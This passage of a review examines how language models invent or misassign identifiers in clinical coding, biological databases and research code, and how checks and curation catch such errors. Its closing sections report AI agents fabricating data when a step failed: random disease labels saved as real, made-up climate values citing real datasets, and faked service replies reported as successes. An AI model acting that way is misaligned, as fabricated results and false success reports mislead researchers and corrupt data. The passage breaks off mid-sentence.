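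In most set-ups, more than 99% of the malformed codes had a wrong check digit. The main exception is GPT-5.2 in the mention-based set-up, where 27% of the invented codes had an impossible partition identifier. Some of these may have had a correct check digit, so a program should test both. The tests need only a few lines of code and don't require a copy of SNOMED CT.

In their conclusion, however, Born and colleagues say that "roughly one-third" of erroneous codes are malformed. The most likely explanation is that they gave the share of all distinct codes instead of the share of erroneous codes. Malformed codes average 36% of all the distinct codes that the models produced without retrieval, which is close to one-third. The same mistake would explain the statement that 4.5% of erroneous codes are outdated, since the detailed results give about that figure as a share of all distinct codes.

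A detection rate of 96% to 99% is higher than expected by chance, because about one guess in ten should pass the check-digit test. Many of the guesses that pass probably match a code that SNOMED CT has issued. Those codes are misassigned rather than invented, and a check digit cannot detect them.

Misassigned codes were a larger problem than nonexistent ones. When Opus 4.6 had the spans, 45% of its codes matched the reference answer, 41% were real codes that did not match, and 14% did not exist. Removing every nonexistent code would raise accuracy to only 52% for Opus 4.6 and 35% for GPT-5.2.

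### Who wrote the reference answers

The reference answers behind these accuracy figures come from an interested party. All seven researchers work for emtelligent, which sells a competing system, entity-paradigm. They used it to re-annotate the discharge summaries, then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, remove the labels it judged wrong. It removed 13% of the labels, including one that coded "he admitted that he had lost 10 lbs" as a hospital admission.

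Born and colleagues state that this favours their own product, and they present its score only as an upper bound. It also disadvantages the language models. The original dataset coded "Creat" in a list of blood results as "creatinine measurement", but the new version codes it as "creatinine measurement, serum", so a model that gave the original answer would now be marked wrong. Some of the 41% are probably defensible choices like this.

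The bias can't affect the rate of invented codes, because whether a code exists depends only on the SNOMED CT release. KIRI, an open-source program that won the original competition on this dataset, produced no invented codes because it selects codes from a dictionary.

### What retrieval gained and lost

Retrieval nearly eliminated invented codes. GPT-5.2 produced none, and the two Claude models produced one each, for "leptomeningeal enhancement" and "foot drop". The other scores also changed. In the table below, precision is the share of a model's labels that match the reference, and recall is the share of reference labels that the model found. Overlap compares the characters that the model and the reference assign to each concept, then averages over concepts.

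| Model | Set-up | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Mention-based | 72.3% | 45.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Retrieval | 15.6% | 23.3% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mention-based | 68.5% | 55.3% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Retrieval | 20.4% | 25.5% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mention-based | 72.2% | 31.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retrieval | 19.6% | 25.2% | 14.1% |

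Precision fell by more than two thirds for every model. Recall fell by about a fifth for Sonnet 4.5, just under half for GPT-5.2 and just over half for Opus 4.6. If these figures are right, retrieval mostly replaced invented codes with real codes for the wrong concept, and a program can detect only the invented ones.

The drop may be smaller than it appears. The overlap score rose for all three models. It rose further, to between 41% and 45%, when Born and colleagues gave partial credit for concepts with similar meanings, which means many of the wrong choices were close to the right one. GPT-5.2 also had a recall of 45% when it had to find the phrases itself but coded only 30% of them correctly when it was given their locations, so the two mention-based scores may not measure the same thing.

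The search was also basic, comparing each phrase only with official concept names, not synonyms, and returning five candidates. An abbreviation such as "MCV" does not look like "mean corpuscular volume", so the right concept may often have been missing from the list. Born and colleagues did not try to optimise the search because they were mainly interested in invented codes.

*OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a better search on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary for the signs and symptoms of disease. The search also covered each term's synonyms. On 13,390 phrases, the top result was right 80.8% of the time before any language model was used. Training the search on the ontology raised this to 82.6%, and having GPT-5.6 Sol rank the candidates by their names, synonyms and definitions raised it to 86.7%. A further step that used the ontology's hierarchy added only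 0.1 percentage points.

On a smaller sample, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Opus 5 or either of two DeepSeek models changed accuracy by less than one point. A team with a limited budget should therefore improve its search before paying for a better model. Accuracy was 99.9% for exact matches but 58% for phrases that shared no words with any listed name of the right term. Song and colleagues started from phrases that somebody had already extracted, so their system skipped the extraction step, where Born's models missed many phrases.

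Other teams have found that models seldom invent codes when they can choose from a list. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) gave 33 models the results of a search for primary-care codes, and most of them almost never invented a code. Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*, offered the model ten candidates and let it answer "none". Without that option, a model has to pick a wrong code whenever the search fails.

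A poor lookup tool can also cause problems. *MTDiag* (2026) describes an attempt to label medical cases with identifiers from the UMLS, a system that links many medical vocabularies. MedGemma, Google's medical model, confidently made up identifiers, so the team tried the official UMLS search service instead. Exact matching missed too many terms, and looser matching ranked superficially similar names too highly.

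Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, discarded every SNOMED CT code their model suggested. They kept the model's name for the condition and used ordinary software to find the code. For ICD-10-CM, the American system of diagnosis codes, they looked up the model's suggested code in the official table. Of 53,746 diagnoses, 83.2% passed this check at once, 4.5% got a code by matching the name, 7.3% kept an unconfirmed code with a warning flag, and 5.0% received no code.

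The program accepted a suggestion if the code existed and was specific enough for billing, but it did not compare the code's description with the diagnosis. A real code for the wrong disease would have passed, so the 83.2% is not an accuracy rate. Comparing the two descriptions, as in the check on gene symbols, would catch these errors, although doctors' wording varies much more than gene symbols do.

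### Codes that rarely appear in print

Hier and colleagues offer an explanation for why models fail on concepts as common as the abbreviated blood tests. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, for the identifiers of 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology and 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for parts of the cell. They requested the code alone and did not give "I don't know" as an option.

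| | Human Phenotype Ontology | Gene Ontology (cell parts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o correct | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B correct | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Average appearances of a term in PubMed Central | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average appearances of its identifier | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Terms that no database entry uses | 40.4% | 54.4% |

In PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers, the phenotype terms appear about eight times as often as the Gene Ontology terms, but their identifiers appear only a ninth as often. The models did about half as well on the phenotype terms, so a term being common evidently helps them little when its identifier is rare.

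Hier and colleagues compared nine predictors of whether the models would give the right code, including the length of the term and its depth in the ontology. The strongest were measures of exposure: how often papers print the identifier, and how often curators have used the term to describe a disease or a protein. For terms that curators had never used, the models were right 0.3% of the time in the phenotype ontology and 0.4% in the Gene Ontology. The overall scores imply that, for terms curators had used, the models were right roughly 15% of the time in the phenotype ontology and a little under 40% in the Gene Ontology.

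This is compatible with the finding by Born and colleagues that the frequency of a concept hardly mattered, because they counted how often concepts occur in discharge summaries. Doctors write "MCV 88" in these summaries without adding the SNOMED CT code, so a test can appear in many of them without giving a model any chance to learn its code.

Unexpectedly, the models did better on phenotype identifiers that begin with three zeros, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, even after allowing for how often the terms are used. Hier and colleagues suggest that the software splits these numbers into more predictable tokens. Another possibility is that low numbers belong to older terms, which have had longer to appear in web pages and other text that PubMed Central does not cover. Neither explanation accounts for the negligible effect in the Gene Ontology.

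These are correlations, but an earlier paper found a similar pattern. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested models on the Gene Ontology and two other vocabularies. According to Pericharla and colleagues, its main result was a strong correlation between accuracy and how often a concept and its identifier appear together on the web.

In the 2026 journal version of their study, Pericharla and colleagues tested GPT-4o on two labels for the same human genes, the symbol and the official number. The gene with the symbol TP53, for example, has the number HGNC:11998. GPT-4o gave the right symbol 98.7% of the time but the right number only 8.5% of the time. Both labels refer to the same gene, so unfamiliarity with its biology can't explain the gap. The symbol resembles the gene's name and appears in print thousands of times more often than the number.

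They also repeated their training experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, this time on 600 pairs from each vocabulary. The model newly learned 42.8% of the Gene Ontology codes, 20.7% of the phenotype codes and only 1.2% of the gene numbers, although every pair received the same amount of training. It tended to learn identifiers that were already more common in the literature. But phenotype codes and gene numbers appear in papers about equally often, so frequency in papers can't fully explain the difference.

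Models are even worse at identifying a term from its code. GPT-4o named the right term for 17% of the Gene Ontology identifiers and none of the phenotype identifiers, so asking it what a code stands for is not a reliable way to check the code.

An answer with a wrong identifier can still be useful. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o suggested phenotype terms for 27 photographs of patients with rare diseases. Of its 117 suggestions, 67 had the wrong identifier and 40 were made-up terms. Yet junior doctors who saw the suggestions and could also search the ontology described the photographs correctly 67% of the time, compared with 20% for doctors who only had the search. The expert panel decided the correct answers after seeing the doctors' responses, which could have influenced the result, but the gap is large. The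 suggestions probably helped by giving the doctors the right words to search for on the ontology's website, which then supplied the code.

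## Language models in the curation of biological databases

A wrong identifier in a reference database affects everyone who downloads the database, and other databases may copy it. The main safeguard against such errors is curators, the experts who read papers and enter the findings in structured form. Biologists call the databases that curators write knowledgebases, to distinguish them from repositories, which store what researchers deposit.

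*Empowering biological knowledgebases*, a perspective by Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues published in January 2026, describes how curators work and where language models have begun to help them. Valerie Wood works on PomBase, the knowledgebase for fission yeast. The paper estimates that there are 100 to 200 full-time professional curators worldwide, which explains much of the interest in automation.

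### From a paper to a database entry

One PomBase entry describes hta1, a yeast gene that encodes a histone, a protein that DNA wraps around. It gives the histone the function GO:0140463, "chromatin-protein adaptor activity", because the histone's modified form recruits the protein Crb2 when DNA is damaged. The evidence code IMP means that the curator inferred the function from a mutant, and PMID:24806815 identifies the paper that reported it. The entry depends on identifiers for two genes, a function and a paper, and any of them could be wrong.

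| Stage | What the curator does | Where models help |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Picks papers with suitable findings | Classifiers rank new papers by relevance |
| Identification | Links each gene, protein or chemical to its identifier | Text-mining programs highlight names and suggest identifiers |
| Extraction | Records each finding with an ontology term, evidence code and source | Language models propose entries and quote the supporting text |
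| Checking and release | Reviews the entries for a new version | Language models draft summaries and look for inconsistencies |

Mistakes in selecting papers do little harm, because curators are used to discarding irrelevant ones. At most 2% to 3% of the papers in PubMed suit UniProt, the main database of protein sequences and functions. Mistakes in identifying genes are a greater risk, because models struggle with gene names that are also English words and with papers that cover several species. The journal *microPublication Biology*, which checks gene names before it publishes a paper, still needs a separate dictionary for each species to avoid false matches.

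Language models could save the most time in extraction. GOFlowLLM, one of the systems that Wood and colleagues describe, has a model follow the Gene Ontology's flowcharts for microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate genes. In 56.7 hours it read 6,996 papers and proposed 1,826 entries. Curators who reviewed a sample agreed with the chosen term in 86.7% of cases. If the sample was representative, about 240 of the proposals used a term that a curator would reject. Since the flowcharts lead to a limited set of terms, most of these were presumably real terms assigned incorrectly.

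The curators saw the model's reasoning and the passage it relied on, and they usually didn't open the paper. This cut the time per entry by about 80%. But because the curators judged the model's output by evidence the model had selected, they could miss a sentence elsewhere in the paper that contradicts the passage.

Some biological databases already publish text generated by language models. By March 2024, InterPro, a database of protein families, contained over 3,000 generated summaries. RNAcentral, a database of RNA molecules that do not code for proteins, has over 4,600. RNAcentral's system has the model compare each summary with its source sentences and rewrite it up to four times, which raises the pass rate from about 85% to 97%. These figures are not accuracy rates, because the model checks its own summaries. The Gene Ontology's editors also use AI agents for routine work on the ontology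 itself.

The Gene Ontology has stricter rules for gene functions extracted from papers. A trained curator must check the evidence behind each AI-derived entry before it counts as a standard experimental annotation. Wood and colleagues know of no case in which a core biological database they cover accepted AI-extracted data without human oversight.

Once a database releases an entry, other databases reuse it. Curators have taken 1.2 million Gene Ontology annotations from experiments, and people or programs have used these to infer over a billion more for other genes.

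Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022) explain in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* that sequence databases are just as closely connected. When a researcher deposits a DNA sequence in GenBank, the US sequence archive, its protein-coding regions produce new records in protein databases. RefSeq, a collection of higher-quality reference sequences, may then annotate the same sequence again. Any of these records may later serve as the basis for annotating a new one.

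### Asking for the identifier and its label

AI4Curation's *How to Make Identifiers Hallucination-Resistant*, a guide for curators who use AI, recommends a simple defence. The model must supply every identifier together with its official label, and software then makes three checks:

1. Format: does the string follow the registry's pattern, such as "GO:" and seven digits?
2. Existence: does the registry return a record for it?
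3. Match: is the label in that record the same as the label the model gave?

The first three rows below use the guide's own examples, and the other two show a malformed code and an error that no check detects.

| What the model writes | Format | Existence | Match | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO:0005515, "protein binding" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Accepted |
| GO:0005515, "DNA binding" | Pass | Pass | Fail | Rejected |
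| GO:9999999, "made up function" | Pass | Fail | Not reached | Rejected |
| GO:5515, "protein binding" | Fail | Not reached | Not reached | Rejected |
| GO:0005515, "protein binding", for a protein that the paper shows binding only to DNA | Pass | Pass | Pass | Accepted, but wrong |

The second row has a misassigned identifier, which a lookup alone would accept. The label shows that the intended term was DNA binding, whose code is GO:0003677. When the label is checked too, a guessed number passes only if it is the one correct number out of ten million.

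The same method works for papers. The guide pairs PubMed ID 10802651 with the title "Gene Ontology: tool for the unification of biology", so a reference that gives that ID with a different title would fail the check.

The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. The method compares a model's answer only with the registry, not with the evidence, so a curator still has to read the paper. As with renamed genes, a strict comparison can also reject a correct entry, for example when the model gives a synonym.

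AI4Curation also notes that the method is harder to apply where a registry has no good programming interface, where identifiers are less standardised, and where the data are very new or change quickly. Lookups also fail when a network is down, so a team has to decide in advance whether to reject entries that could not be checked or set them aside for review. If the program accepted them instead, a temporary fault would let unchecked identifiers through without warning.

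The model must write the label itself, because if a program fills it in from the registry afterwards, the label always matches the registry and the check detects nothing. The guide reports that the method works quite well but gives no measurements, so how much it reduces errors in practice is unknown.

Another option is to ask the model for names instead of identifiers. Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues (2024), in *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT models lists of genes and asked them to name the functions the genes shared. Ordinary software then matched the names to Gene Ontology terms, so every identifier was real. But many of the terms did not fit the genes, and the models, all now old, often named functions that a standard statistical test did not support.

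### Ontologies as checkers

Besides labels, an ontology can contain statements about which kinds of things may be related, and a program can use these to look for mistakes. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) measured how well this works.

Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered 210 questions about UniProt three times each. UniProt was stored as a knowledge graph, a database that records facts as links between entities. For each question, a model wrote a query, ran it and reported the results. A checker then compared the query and its results with an ontology. For example, if only people have birth dates in the ontology and no city is a person, the checker flags a query for the birth date of Dublin.

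Orzechowski and colleagues compared three sources for the rules. UniProt's curators wrote the first ontology. A program derived the second from patterns in the data. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote others from a summary of the data, in some cases with the names masked to give it fewer cues for recalling the published version. As a baseline, the simplest check used no ontology and flagged any query that returned no results.

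| Source of the check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Curators' ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Ontology derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Ontologies written by Claude from masked names | 5.0% | 1.8% |

The curators' ontology caught the most errors of these four, but it was hardly better than flagging answers at random. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 answers are wrong. At these rates, the check would flag 47 wrong answers and 126 correct ones, so 27% of its flags would be right, compared with 25% for random flags.

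The handling of flagged answers therefore matters a great deal. When the checker sent the model the rule it had broken and prompted it to try again, the model corrected 28.3% of the flagged wrong answers and made only 1.0% of the flagged correct ones wrong. In the example, that would correct about 13 answers and ruin one. Deleting every flagged entry from a database would remove 47 wrong entries and 126 correct ones.

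Many false alarms came from faults in the databases' ontologies. UniProt's ontology declares that a property called "maximum" holds decimal numbers, but all 139 of its values are whole numbers. The ontology of Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, omits four properties that each appear at least 15,000 times in the data. In an audit of false alarms on UniProt, the most common cause was a query that used a term the ontology did not declare. Publishers could find such gaps by comparing the ontology with the data before each release.

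The identifier-plus-label check largely avoids this problem, because a registry lists every identifier it has issued. The check can still raise the same kind of false alarm if a team compares new identifiers with an old copy of the registry.

To see which errors the checks missed, Orzechowski and colleagues also put faults into correct queries:

| Fault in the query | Query returned nothing | Curators' ontology flagged it | Data-derived ontology flagged it |
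|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Item replaced by one of a different type | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% |
| Item replaced by another of the same type | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Changed meaning, such as a minimum in place of a maximum | 41.2% | 0% | 0% |

Invented identifiers were among the easiest faults to catch. Running the query exposed slightly more of them than checking it against either ontology did, but about a fifth of the queries with invented identifiers still returned a result. For example, a query that counts matches can return zero, which looks like an answer.

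The checks missed most misassigned identifiers. If a model uses one protein's identifier in place of another's, every type is still correct, so the swap doesn't violate the ontology. The models' real errors were also hard to catch, because almost all their wrong answers returned plausible results. In a sample of 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, the most common mistakes were following the wrong links through the graph and applying the wrong filter.

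A language model acting as a judge, given both the question and the query, did detect changes of meaning, catching all 41 it was shown. On real answers, however, acting on the faults it reported spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. The judge also requires a model call for every answer, which the ontology checks do not.

### Looking for invented identifiers in released databases

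A search for reports on the Gene Ontology, the Cell Ontology and Mondo, a disease ontology, found warnings and guidance but no confirmed case of a released version containing an identifier invented by a language model. The search did not cover UniProt, GenBank, Wikidata, dataset descriptions or ClinVar, a database of human genetic variants and their links to disease.

Most warnings about using language models in curation are general. *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research* (Manda, 2025) lists factual errors and hallucinations among the risks of using models to build ontologies. The review's suggested safeguards include retrieving identifiers instead of generating them, testing new entries for logical consistency, keeping an audit trail and having a person approve each change.

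The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that curators' reviews work, at least in the best-funded databases, but it is weak because an invented identifier could easily go unreported. An automatic check may reject the identifier before release, or a curator may correct it without recording that a model wrote it. Wood and colleagues recommend that databases agree on a common way to flag AI-generated content, which suggests that they do not yet have one.

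A wrong identifier also doesn't show how the error arose. If it belongs to another gene, it looks the same as a curator's mistake. Nobody could attribute it to a model without the original prompt and output, which databases rarely publish.

The source of a database error is rarely visible. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* describes an exception, in which 99 protein entries contain "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative". The typo made it easy to trace how the description was copied. Many of the proteins are similar to one another, which indicates that software copied it from one record to the next.

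Where a fabricated identifier could appear depends on the database. The Gene Ontology issues its own codes, so a code in its official list exists by definition, even if a language model suggested the term. A fabricated identifier is more likely to appear in the links to other databases or in the PubMed numbers that support a definition. Goudey and colleagues explain that GenBank's submitters write the annotations and only they can correct them. A reader who finds an error has to persuade the submitter to fix it.

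### Predictions that carry a label

UniProt openly publishes millions of annotations that no curator has read. It has two parts, Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL. According to EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*, experts annotate and review the entries in Swiss-Prot, and automatic systems use those entries as a guide to annotate part of TrEMBL. TrEMBL is by far the larger, with about 253 million proteins in 2025.

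Many proteins in the UniProt database had no informative name, so Google Research and the European Bioinformatics Institute, which helps run UniProt, used a language model to name them. The model, ProtNLM, writes a name for a protein based on its amino acid sequence. EMBL's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation* reports over 40 million new annotations, and MaizeGDB, a maize genetics database, reports about 49 million newly annotated proteins. At one minute per name, 200 curators would need more than two years of full-time work to read 49 million names.

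ProtNLM can give a protein the wrong name, but it does not invent identifiers. UniProt had already issued an accession number for each protein, and the model only filled in the description. UniProt also labels these names as the model's predictions, so users can exclude them and UniProt can find and replace them all if a better model becomes available.

Such caution is reasonable. Wood and colleagues describe a different project that used deep learning to predict the functions of 295 *E. coli* enzymes. Experts who reviewed the predictions found that about 30% were already in UniProt, and they could clearly refute another 60%. ProtNLM may well be more accurate, since naming a protein is often easier than predicting the exact reaction it speeds up.

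A label helps only if it stays with the data. MaizeGDB extracted the maize proteins into separate files and kept "ProtNLM" in the file names. A researcher who copies a row from one of these files into another table would have to add the label separately.

### How errors pass from old records to new ones

Most proteins in the databases have never been studied experimentally. Software annotates them by copying the annotation of a similar protein. The copy can be wrong because the original was wrong, or because the two proteins do different things despite their similarity. Software may then copy the new annotation to another protein.

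Walter Gilks and colleagues published a mathematical model of this process in 2002, comparing it to percolation, the way water seeps through rock. Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005), in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, then extended the model to databases with several levels of quality. A simpler equation than theirs is enough to show the mechanism:

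p = f·e + (1 − f)·[x + (1 − x)·c]

Here p is the probability that a new record is wrong, and x is the share of existing records that are wrong. A fraction f of new records come from experiments, with an error rate of e. Software copies the rest from existing records chosen at random, and a correct annotation has a probability c of being wrong for the protein it is copied to. The equation assumes that nobody corrects errors and that a second mistake never cancels the first.

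Suppose 10% of new records come from experiments and the rest are copied from existing records. Suppose also that 2% of the experimental records are wrong and 5% of copies introduce a new error. If 2% of the database is already wrong, the chance that the next record is wrong is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 6.4%. That is more than three times the current error rate, so the error rate rises as the database grows. The last column below repeats the calculation with only 1% of new records coming from experiments.

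| Growth of the database | Share wrong, 10% from experiments | Share wrong, 1% from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 times larger | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| 100 times larger | 16.8% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 times larger | 21.2% | 29.5% |
| Without limit | 32.4% | 83.5% |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. Nearly all the damage comes from copying annotations that were themselves copied. If software copied only from records based on experiments, each copy would have a 6.9% chance of being wrong, however large the database became. Software can follow that rule only if databases record where each annotation came from, which is a strong argument for recording it. Goudey and colleagues note that databases often do not document the source of a copied annotation.

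The equation also applies to a wrong identifier that databases copy unchanged between records for the same gene. Copying adds no new errors, so c is zero and the share of wrong records need not rise, but the number of wrong records still grows with the database. Someone who finds the same wrong identifier in five databases may mistake this for five independent confirmations.

In 2009, *Annotation Error in Public Databases* compared over 7,000 enzyme sequences with a set of well-studied families. Error levels had increased over time and were high in every database it examined except Swiss-Prot, where curators review the entries.

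Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, added known numbers of errors to the Gene Ontology's data and used the effect to estimate how many were already there. They estimated an error rate of 49% for annotations based on sequence similarity and 13% to 18% for the others. In the simplified model, that gap would require about ten successive copies at c = 5%, or a single copy at c = 40%. The data are from 2006, and the methods and rules for copying have changed since.

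A single wrong record can make a correct one look wrong. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a program that assigned the enzyme P94598 to class EC 1.4.1.4 with certainty, although Swiss-Prot listed it as EC 1.4.1.3. The program had relied on a similar protein, P95544, which Swiss-Prot listed as EC 1.4.1.4. When the researchers read the paper behind that entry, they found that P95544 belonged to EC 1.4.1.3. After they corrected its class, the program classified P94598 correctly.

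When curators correct an error in one database entry, copies of it can remain in others. *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?* (2013) traced individual sentences through successive versions of UniProt. Over 8,000 sentences remained in other entries after curators had removed them from the entries where they first appeared. In a sample of these sentences, about 30% seemed to be wrong.

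## Invented software packages and functions in research code

A wrong identifier can go unnoticed in a database, but a program can't run until the computer finds the software it names. Most research code relies on packages, which are collections of functions that other people have written and published. Package registries store them under unique names. PyPI, the registry for Python, has about 857,000 names, and npm, the registry for JavaScript, has about 4.2 million, according to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). Biologists who work in R mostly use CRAN and Bioconductor. The command `pip install biopython` downloads whatever PyPI holds under the name biopython, and the line `import Bio` then loads it into a program.

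A model can invent a whole package, a function within a real package, or an argument, which is a setting that the user passes to a function. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) lists the errors that typically follow in Python:

| What the model invented | Typical error |
|---|---|
| A package | Module not found |
| A function in a real package | Attribute error or import error |
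| An argument of a real function | Type error |

An invented package or function normally stops the program and produces an error message containing the missing name. This usually makes it easier to notice than an invented gene identifier, which can drop out of a table join without any warning. But Python looks up a function only when it reaches the line that calls it, so an analysis can run for hours before it fails.

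Invented arguments are the least likely to raise an error, especially in R, where many functions accept extra arguments and ignore those they don't recognise. Suppose a researcher wants the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 without the highest and lowest values. The correct call is `mean(x, trim = 0.2)`, which gives 3. If a model writes `trimmed = 0.2` instead, R returns the ordinary average, 22, without raising an error. Some Python functions also accept arbitrary arguments and can fail the same way.

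### Invented names in scientific code

*Chemical classification program synthesis using generative artificial intelligence* (2025) looked for nonexistent functions in model-written programs that sort molecules into classes. These functions were rare, except that Claude frequently called "rdDecomposition", supposedly part of RDKit, a widely used chemistry library. The researchers found no such function in RDKit's released code or development history, so it was not a real function that had since been removed.

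*Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* tested R and Python code that models had written to make predictions from biomedical data. Among the four models that completed any task, the R code worked in 14 of 16 cases and the Python code in 7 of 16. Some programs failed because they tried to load nonexistent packages. Others could not download data from GEO, a public archive of gene-activity measurements, or selected variables that were not in the dataset. R had an advantage with GEO because Bioconductor's manuals contain worked examples of loading GEO data, so the gap between the languages reflects differences in documentation more than invented packages.

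Models invent functions much more often when they work with unpublished code. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) tested four models on 200 code snippets from an internal project at Huawei. On average, the models invented 12.75% of calls to outside libraries and 85.25% of calls to the project's own functions. A laboratory's private scripts are also absent from the training text, so a model that hasn't been given them will probably guess the function names. Current coding agents can open the files and read the names, which should prevent many of these errors.

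Models also confuse programming languages. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B suggested Python packages for working with tools from ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre. Two of the packages did not exist in Python, but one has the same name as a real R package for downloading the centre's data. The paper counts another suggestion, `iris`, as valid, but the Met Office's weather-data library Iris is on PyPI as `scitools-iris`, so installing `iris` would probably fetch something else.

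### How often models invent packages

Most later work builds on the measurement in *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025. The researchers gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow, along with tasks that another model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Only about 7% of the output contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones the task called for. They then compared every name with lists from PyPI and npm.

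The models gave 2.23 million package names, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) did not exist. The average share of nonexistent names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for openly available ones. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had led a model to invent a package name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Asking a model twice is a poor test of whether a package exists, because the model may well repeat the same invention.

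In April 2026, Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models:

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since.

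Churilov concludes that these models are at the level of the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is only rough, because the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues deliberately avoided import statements and mostly asked the models for lists of packages. A model may well make more mistakes when asked for a list than when writing code. If so, the newer models have improved less than they appear to have.

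Import statements are hard to check against a registry because the imported name often differs from the registered one, as with `Bio` and biopython. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many correct import statements as inventions. Fixing this and several smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Modules that come with Python cause a similar problem, since they need no entry in PyPI. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), counting them as inventions would have raised the average Python rate for eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%.

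Different models sometimes invent the same name. Churilov found 104 nonexistent package names that all five tested models produced. Of these, 54 differed from a registered package's name by one character, a difference that a human reader can easily overlook.

The rates also apply only when the user hasn't already mentioned a nonexistent package. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a prompt where a user with a deadline asks for help with an npm package that doesn't exist. Sixteen of 17 models went along with the request. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, usage examples, a list of options and a security tip. A researcher who slightly misremembers a package's name could get equally convincing instructions.

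There is much less evidence on coding agents. An agent that runs its code receives the "not found" error and can try another package, so fewer invented names should remain in the finished program. In a 100-task test by TrendAI, a security vendor, agents with web search invented about half as many names as models alone, but still produced one or two on some of the most complex tasks. Churilov did not test agents, so the rates in the table shouldn't be applied to them.

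### When the error never reaches the user

Programmers often wrap risky code in an error handler, which tells the program what to do if something fails. A careless handler can turn a loud failure into a silent one. This example uses the function that Claude invented for RDKit:

`try:`
`    fragments = Chem.rdDecomposition(mol)`
`except Exception:`
`    fragments = [mol]`

The call fails for every molecule, and the handler discards the error and returns the whole molecule as a single fragment. A table of fragment counts would then contain a 1 in every row, and a researcher might conclude that none of the molecules can be broken down.

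Agents can fabricate on a larger scale by making up data when a step fails. *GenoMAS* (2025) describes a system of agents that analyses gene activity in public datasets. In GSE90074, a dataset on atherosclerosis, an agent could not read which samples came from patients with the disease, so it wrote code that labelled 40% of the samples as cases at random and gave each sample a random age between 40 and 80. It then joined these labels to the real gene measurements, so any link between a gene and the disease was noise.

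The system's automatic check tested only whether the labels were reasonably distributed, so the table passed and the system saved it as usable. The agent recorded in the log that it had generated synthetic clinical data "for testing purposes only", but a program that loads the table would not read the log. The accession number would also have misled anyone who looked it up, because it belongs to a real dataset that never contained those labels.

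In the Earth sciences, *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports that agents in early development also made up climate averages and lookup tables, then cited real datasets as their source. The developers then banned synthetic substitutes and required any tool that can't reach its data to return an explicit failure that names what is missing. In physics, *PRBench* (2026) found that some agents, after running into errors or slow code, wrote fabricated numbers into correctly formatted output files. In one simulation of a quantum system, several of the resulting figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

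*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested this behaviour directly with tasks that an agent could not complete honestly. When tasks required a call to an unavailable outside service, six of the seven models substituted a mock call. Qwen 3.5 wrote a complete fake reply, including a message identifier and usage statistics, and reported its analysis as if the call had succeeded.

Other tasks supplied an empty or nearly empty data file. Each of the seven models attempted three such tasks three times, with and without instructions that forbade it to stop or report failure:

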